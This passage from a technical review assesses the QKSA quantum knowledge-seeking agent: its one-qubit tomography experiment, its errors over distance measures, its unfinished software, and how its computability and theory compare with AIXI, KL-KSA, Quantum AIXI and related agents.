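These rules also do little to favour a good cost function, because none of them counts the resources an agent has used. An agent that picks fast methods might finish learning sooner and so reproduce sooner, but the rules don't penalise an agent that wastes memory while staying below the hard limit. Sarkar and colleagues nevertheless expect the population to converge on methods that suit the available resources. In the conference paper, they expect this even if the environment changes, provided that it changes more slowly than the agents learn. They give no proof or simulation of this convergence.

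### The one-qubit experiment

Sarkar and colleagues report a single experiment, in the December 2021 preprint. The environment was a random unitary (a reversible, noiseless operation) on one qubit. They used trace distance as the utility, averaged the results over 20 random circuits and plotted up to 1,024 trials.

The agent could choose between two versions of entanglement-assisted tomography. One worked to 5 decimal places and kept 16,384 steps of history, while the other worked to 8 decimal places and kept 8,192 steps. Longer histories take more time to process, and whether the extra decimals help depends on the environment, so Sarkar and colleagues present the choice as hard for a person to make in advance.

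Over the plotted run, though, the two versions are nearly identical. Neither history window fills up within 1,024 trials, so both versions would use the same data. The number of decimals hardly matters either, because estimating a probability of one half from 1,024 trials gives a standard error of about 0.016, more than a thousand times larger than one unit in the fifth decimal place. A real test of the selection mechanism would need a run well beyond 8,192 trials, or two methods that differ in a more important way.

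The model settled down during the test, as the perceived utility, which is how far the model actually moved at each step, fell towards zero. Sarkar and colleagues also plotted the distance between the model and the true process. They could calculate this distance because they had chosen the circuits themselves, but an agent facing an unknown process couldn't.

This is a reasonable check that the tomography works, but almost any working estimator would probably show the same pattern. Sarkar and colleagues do not compare the agent with one that picks its measurements at random or follows a fixed schedule, so the results don't show that choosing measurements by predicted utility helped. They also don't say which of the two versions the agent preferred or which cost function it used, and they show no evolution over generations.

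The main practical suggestion is to use the falling utility as a signal to stop running tomography trials. Experimenters often fix the number of trials in advance and run more than they need. If the model has almost stopped changing, they could stop early, even without knowing the true process.

The difficulty is that movement shrinks faster than error. Take the fraction-of-zeros estimator from the previous section, with a true probability of one half:

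| Trials | Expected movement from the next trial | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 0.0020 | 0.031 |
| 1,024 | 0.0005 | 0.016 |

Quadrupling the number of trials cuts the movement to a quarter but the error only to a half. By 1,024 trials the error is about 32 times the movement, so anyone using the movement to judge accuracy would stop far too early. If the statistics of the estimator are known, this can be corrected, but then the standard error formula gives a stopping rule directly.

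In the preprint's abstract, Sarkar and colleagues claim to "demonstrate" that QKSA can speed up variational quantum algorithms, in which a classical computer repeatedly adjusts the settings of a quantum circuit to improve its result. Sarkar and colleagues did not run such an algorithm or report how many trials QKSA would save. They base the claim only on the stopping argument. In the conference paper, they report no experiment and mention variational algorithms only as a possible application.

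### The two rejected distances

Sarkar and colleagues write that Bures distance and Hilbert–Schmidt distance did not perform well in the experiment because the distance between the agent's initial model and the Choi matrix of a unitary is close to zero. Under the standard definitions, that distance is not close to zero.

The initial model for one qubit is a 4-by-4 matrix with 1/4 in each diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. The Choi matrix of a unitary has one eigenvalue equal to 1 and three equal to 0. Whichever unitary it is, subtracting the initial model leaves eigenvalues of 3/4, −1/4, −1/4 and −1/4. A notebook on Wolfram Cloud computes the Hilbert–Schmidt distance as the square root of the trace of the squared difference, which here is

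$$\sqrt{\tfrac{9}{16} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{16}} \approx 0.87$$

The documentation of toqito, a software library for quantum information, gives the Bures distance as √(2(1−F)), where F is the fidelity, a measure of how much two states overlap. With the definition of fidelity in lecture slides from the University of Waterloo (2017), F is 1/2 in this case, so the Bures distance is 1, out of a maximum of about 1.41.

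Neither distance is close to zero. The two measures may well have performed badly in the experiment, but the stated reason can't explain this unless the software used an unusual definition or contained an error.

In the plots, the axis for the distance to the true process runs to 1.6, although trace distance with its usual factor of one half cannot exceed 1. The starting distance is 0.75 with the factor and 1.5 without it, which would fit the axis, so Sarkar and colleagues probably left the factor out. That would double every utility without changing which action is best.

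### The software

Sarkar and colleagues describe their Python and Qiskit software as a full proof of concept of the framework. The project's GitHub page, Advanced Research Centre's *Quantum Knowledge Seeking Agent*, suggests that important parts were unfinished. The latest pre-release on the page is version 9. The page lists the LEAST metrics for tomography and "smart QPT [quantum process tomography] based on action-perception history" as work in progress for version 13. The second item sounds like the agent's central idea of using past results to choose the next measurement.

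The page lists the reward and replication policy for tomography, and a hypervisor that automatically runs newly generated agents, only as planned upgrades. The page has no date, and the developers may have written code without updating the list. Still, the same pieces are missing from the experiment, which shows a model converging but no population of agents evolving.

Another planned upgrade is to combine the agent with a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved the change is worthwhile. Such an agent could in principle change how it learns and how it searches for improvements, so the term "recursive self-improvement" would fit it much better than an agent that makes random changes to a cost formula.

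## What can be computed, and how the agent differs from AIXI and its relatives

The QKSA software chooses from a short list of tomography methods, which makes it computable but not universal. In the December 2021 preprint, Sarkar and colleagues write that the agent doesn't strictly need the list and could in principle search all programs. No computer can carry out that search in full. The papers therefore use the name QKSA for both a practical agent and an ideal one.

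### Why the ideal agent is incomputable

To evaluate the sum in its equation, the ideal agent has to know which programs turn the history into a Choi matrix. Some programs run for a very long time before they produce one, others run forever, and no general method can tell these apart because the halting problem is undecidable. The agent may never act if it waits for every program, but if it stops one early, it may discard a program with a large weight. AIXI has the same problem, and the two agents also use the same weights if QKSA's cost function is program length alone.

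Some cost functions avoid the problem, although the QKSA papers don't discuss this. Under Levin's formula, which adds length to the logarithm of running time, a program of l bits that runs for t steps gets the weight 2^-l/t. If the agent stops every program after T steps, each can read at most T bits, so the agent has only finitely many to run. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights 2^-l add up to at most 1, so all the programs it cut off have a combined weight of at most 1/T. The agent could compute the sum to any accuracy by raising T, though far too slowly to be practical. But QKSA's cost function mutates, and a mutation that dropped running time would make the sum incomputable again.

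Some incomputable quantities are further out of reach than others. Logicians rank them in the arithmetical hierarchy, which Leike and Hutter used to classify knowledge-seeking agents. Three of its levels matter here:

- A quantity is computable if a program can work it out to any accuracy and then stop.
- It is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, even though nobody can tell when a guess is close enough.
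- On the next level, even such a series requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always knows whether a program will stop.

Leike and Hutter proved that an agent that seeks information up to a finite horizon is limit computable if it is allowed to fall short of the best expected value by a small amount ε. For an agent that must pick the best action, they proved only a weaker bound, one level above limit computable. The difficulty is that when two actions have exactly the same value, successive approximations may keep switching which one is ahead forever. An agent that tolerates a loss of ε can take either. Leike and Hutter left open whether the bound for exact agents can be improved, but they expect that it can't.

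AIXI is also limit computable if it may fall short of optimal by ε, but this guarantee is weak in practice. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, calls the convergence extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

### Bounded search and short lists

In the same paper, Hutter designed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits and gives each one t steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and rates it by expected reward. Because a program could inflate its rating, AIXItl admits only programs for which it has found a proof, up to a set length, that their ratings are never too high. It then takes the action with the highest rating. No program that meets these conditions can achieve a higher rating than AIXItl.

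AIXItl searches for proofs once, at the start. After that, each decision takes time of order t·2^l, because there can be about 2^l programs to run. If l is 100 bits, or about 12 characters of text, that is 1.3 × 10^30 programs. A computer that ran a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years for one decision.

The ideal QKSA would face the same factor of 2^l if it had hard limits on length and time. The practical QKSA replaces 2^l with the number of methods in its pool, which was two in the published experiment. Hutter expected it to be very difficult to remove the factor without giving up universality, and advised builders of practical systems to supply special-purpose algorithms from the start. QKSA follows this advice, but it can't learn a pattern that none of its methods can represent. For example, a short program can perfectly predict a device that flips a qubit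 on every second trial. Standard tomography assumes the process is the same in every trial, so it would reconstruct a process that flips the qubit with probability 1/2 each time.

### The size of the model

Even a short list of methods requires a lot of computation when there are many qubits. For n qubits, the Choi matrix has D^2 rows and D^2 columns, where D = 2^n, and D^4 real numbers determine it. The outcome probabilities must add up to 1 for every input, so only D^4 − D^2 of these numbers are independent. Each extra qubit multiplies that total by about 16.

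The computation needed for the agent's planning grows even faster. Entanglement-assisted tomography with three axes per qubit has 9^n possible measurements with 4^n outcomes each, and the agent works out how its model would change for every combination of measurement and outcome.

| Qubits | Numbers in the model | Hypothetical updates per method and step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 36 |
| 2 | 240 | 1,296 |
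| 5 | 1,047,552 | about 60 million |
| 10 | about 1.1 × 10^12 | about 3.7 × 10^15 |

At eight bytes per number, the ten-qubit model would fill almost 9 terabytes. The agent would also need at least 55 billion trials to collect one bit of information per number, since each trial returns 20 bits.

Shadow tomography can help when the user wants only some properties of the process. The experimenter makes randomly chosen measurements, and an ordinary computer condenses the results into a record called a "shadow" and uses it to estimate those properties. Elija Perrier notes in *Quantum AIXI* (2025) that in certain cases the number of measurements grows only with the logarithm of the number of properties. Going from a thousand properties to a million would then double the number of measurements.

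But a small number of trials doesn't provide enough data to determine all 10^12 numbers of an arbitrary ten-qubit process. QKSA's utility would also have to change, because it is a distance between complete Choi matrices. The agent could instead measure how much its estimates of the selected properties change, but somebody would have to choose those properties. Sarkar and colleagues expect shadow methods to reduce the amount of computation considerably, but they don't work out such a utility.

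### Whether KL-KSA needs a quantum extension

KL-KSA's hypotheses give a separate probability distribution over percepts for every action and history. In the conclusion of the conference paper, Sarkar and colleagues incorrectly write that KL-KSA uses a single distribution. They justify the density-matrix model partly by this supposed limitation, since in a quantum environment the distribution depends on the chosen action.

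QKSA picks a setting from a list and reads bits, so its actions and percepts are classical. Given the Choi matrix of a process, a program can calculate the probability of each outcome for any input and measurement. If a program can also compute the matrix's entries to any accuracy, the process is a computable stochastic environment. Leike and Hutter's version of KL-KSA includes every such environment among its hypotheses, so it can learn the process without any built-in quantum theory. This argument doesn't cover matrices with incomputable entries, but it also doesn't cover a classical coin with an incomputable bias.

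Perrier makes a claim that seems to contradict this, namely that a classical universal mixture gives no weight to local hypotheses that violate Bell inequalities. In the standard Bell test, two experimenters each choose a setting, x and y, and each get an outcome, a and b, all of which are 0 or 1. The probabilities that violate the inequality most strongly in quantum theory are

$$\Pr(a,b \mid x,y) = \frac14\left[1 + \frac{(-1)^{a+b+xy}}{\sqrt2}\right]$$

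A few lines of code can compute this formula. Bell's theorem excludes only local classical models, in which outcome a can't depend on setting y and outcome b can't depend on setting x. A hypothesis in AIXI or KL-KSA receives the whole action, so it can use both settings to work out both outcomes. The mixture therefore includes the right probabilities.

Classical computers are, however, slower than quantum computers at some tasks. Perrier's example is boson sampling, in which identical photons pass through a network of optical components and detectors record where they come out. Computer scientists believe that the time a classical computer needs to reproduce the output probabilities grows exponentially with the number of photons. This slowdown doesn't affect AIXI or KL-KSA, which have unlimited time, but it does affect QKSA, whose agent is an ordinary program, and using density matrices doesn't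 remove it.

QKSA has the advantage of starting with a compact representation, whereas KL-KSA would have to discover the rules of quantum probability by searching through programs. However, QKSA can learn a much smaller set of worlds than KL-KSA can.

### Hypotheses and methods

AIXI's equation weights each hypothesis about the world by 2^-l, the agent's initial degree of belief in it, while QKSA's weights each estimation method by 2^-c(p), which expresses how much the agent prefers to use it. A method with a low c(p) gets a high weight regardless of how accurate its estimates are.

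Suppose a cheap method has a bug and has settled on a probability of about 0.5 for outcome 0, while a more expensive method has settled on about 0.9. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/16, so the odds favour the cheap method by 4 to 1. The next 20 trials give 18 zeros. If these weights were beliefs, Bayes' rule would now favour the expensive method by almost 400 to 1. In QKSA the odds stay at 4 to 1, because the results don't affect what the methods cost. (Costs can change as the history gets longer, but not because a method has predicted badly.)

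This difference affects what one can prove. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives an optimality theorem for a relative of AIXI. It assumes that the agent's mixture gives the true hypothesis an initial weight w above zero, a condition known as a "grain of truth". The mixture then assigns any series of data at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis assigns it. An older theorem by Blackwell and Dubins implies that the mixture's predictions converge to the true ones.

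Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, forms hypotheses only about the rewards it will receive and doesn't model its environment. With suitable settings, its long-run performance still comes within any chosen ε of the best possible. A universal agent therefore doesn't need a model of its environment, as long as it has a weighted set of hypotheses that includes the true one. QKSA models its environment but has no such set, so these proofs don't apply to it.

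AIXI maximizes expected reward under its own prior, but that doesn't ensure good results in every environment. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 result by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee a long-run shortfall of less than a quarter in every environment, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 1. Leike and Hutter report that KL-KSA learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take.

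Sarkar and colleagues prove no theorem of this kind for QKSA. The statistics of tomography are not enough to derive one. A good method converges if the agent keeps making a sufficiently varied set of measurements, but QKSA's choice rule doesn't ensure that it will. Take the simple estimator from earlier, which uses the fraction of zeros so far. If the first trial of a measurement gives a 0, the estimate is 1, and the agent predicts that another trial will not change it. It would then ignore this measurement as long as it expected any other to change its estimates, even if the true probability were 0.6. Many tomography methods avoid such extreme estimates, but a proof would have to assume that the agent uses one of them.

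### Quantum AIXI and quantum speed-ups

QKSA puts a classical agent in a quantum environment, while in Perrier's Quantum AIXI the agent and environment are both quantum systems and can become entangled. Quantum AIXI's actions are reversible quantum operations or measurements. Its hypotheses are processes that a quantum computer can generate, and each has weight 2^-K, where K is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal quantum computer approximate the process. Quantum AIXI maximises expected reward, as AIXI does, and becomes ordinary AIXI when everything in the environment is classical. Perrier cites QKSA only briefly, as an example of tomography in narrower research on quantum AI.

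Perrier states a convergence theorem in which the expected divergence of the agent's beliefs from the true state after t steps is at most a constant divided by t. But Perrier also calls the proof an open question, and the proof sketch has a gap. Perrier argues that the divergence doesn't grow on average and so stays below its initial bound, then divides that bound by t. This step doesn't follow, because a divergence that stayed at the same positive value would never grow but would eventually exceed the divided bound. In the classical theory, the fixed bound applies to the sum of the prediction errors, so dividing it by t bounds the average error.

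In the quantum setting, the agent's measurements also disturb the environment. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, so the agent can't keep a spare to test again. Perrier says Quantum AIXI is impractical because its weights are incomputable and real hardware would need a great deal of error correction.

Quantum computers could also speed up a classical design. Sarkar and colleagues contrast QKSA with two papers that do assume a quantum computer to estimate algorithmic quantities: Catt and Hutter's 2020 introduction to quantum algorithms for universal prediction, and a 2021 paper by Sarkar, Al-Ars and Bertels with applications in genomics. Perrier says Catt and Hutter replace a classical search with Grover's algorithm, which searches N possibilities in about √N steps. A search over 2^100 programs would then take about 2^50 steps, or roughly 10^15. This speedup doesn't make AIXI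 computable. A classical computer with enough time can calculate anything a quantum computer can, so a quantum computer can't solve the halting problem either.

| Agent | What is quantum | What it maximises | Is it computable? | What is proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIXI | Nothing | Expected reward | No, but limit computable to within ε | Best expected reward under its own prior |
| KL-KSA | Nothing, though its hypotheses include quantum processes | Expected information gain | No, but limit computable to within ε | Learns to predict the results of all actions, including those it doesn't take |
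| AIXItl | Nothing | A rating that never exceeds expected reward | Yes, in time of order t·2^l per step | No program within its limits that has a short enough proof gets a higher rating |
| QKSA with a finite pool | The environment | Expected movement of its model, weighted by cost | Yes, but practical only for a few qubits | No optimality or convergence theorem |
| Quantum AIXI | The agent and the environment | Expected reward | No | Convergence is an open question |

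### Quantum processes with memory

QKSA relies on an environment that resets after every trial. Sarkar and colleagues explain that without resets, the Holevo bound, which limits how much classical information a quantum system can yield, would restrict what the agent could learn. *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* (Lumbreras, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies an intermediate case, in which a hidden quantum memory lasts for an episode of L steps and resets only when the next episode begins. At each step, the memory changes according to an unknown process, and a classical agent chooses a measurement and receives an outcome and a reward. The measurement disturbs the memory, so a choice that looks good now can lead to worse results later, which an agent that looks only one step ahead would miss.

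The algorithm keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, whereas QKSA keeps only one estimate per method. Before each episode, the algorithm finds the combination of model and plan with the highest expected reward and follows that plan. The agent does well if the model is right, and otherwise the results help to rule it out.

Lumbreras and colleagues measure performance by regret, the reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. They prove that total regret over K episodes grows no faster than √K, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. If K rises from 100 to 10,000, total regret grows about tenfold, so the average regret per episode falls to about a tenth.

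The theorem requires a memory of finite size and measurements whose effects the agent knows. The outcomes must also contain enough information to reconstruct the memory's state after a measurement. This last condition is hard to meet. When Lumbreras and colleagues apply the algorithm to extracting energy from a series of quantum states, each measurement has only two outcomes, and they restrict the hidden memory to a classical one.

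The algorithm uses the probabilities of outcomes given the agent's actions rather than identifying the true hidden mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce exactly the same outcomes. KL-KSA's hypotheses describe an environment in the same way, so its class also includes processes with a finite quantum memory and computable parameters, although QKSA excludes them.

In simulations of the energy task with episodes of three to five steps, the total energy wasted grew more and more slowly as the agent learned. Lumbreras and colleagues also plotted results for an agent that chose actions at random, a comparison the QKSA experiment did not include.
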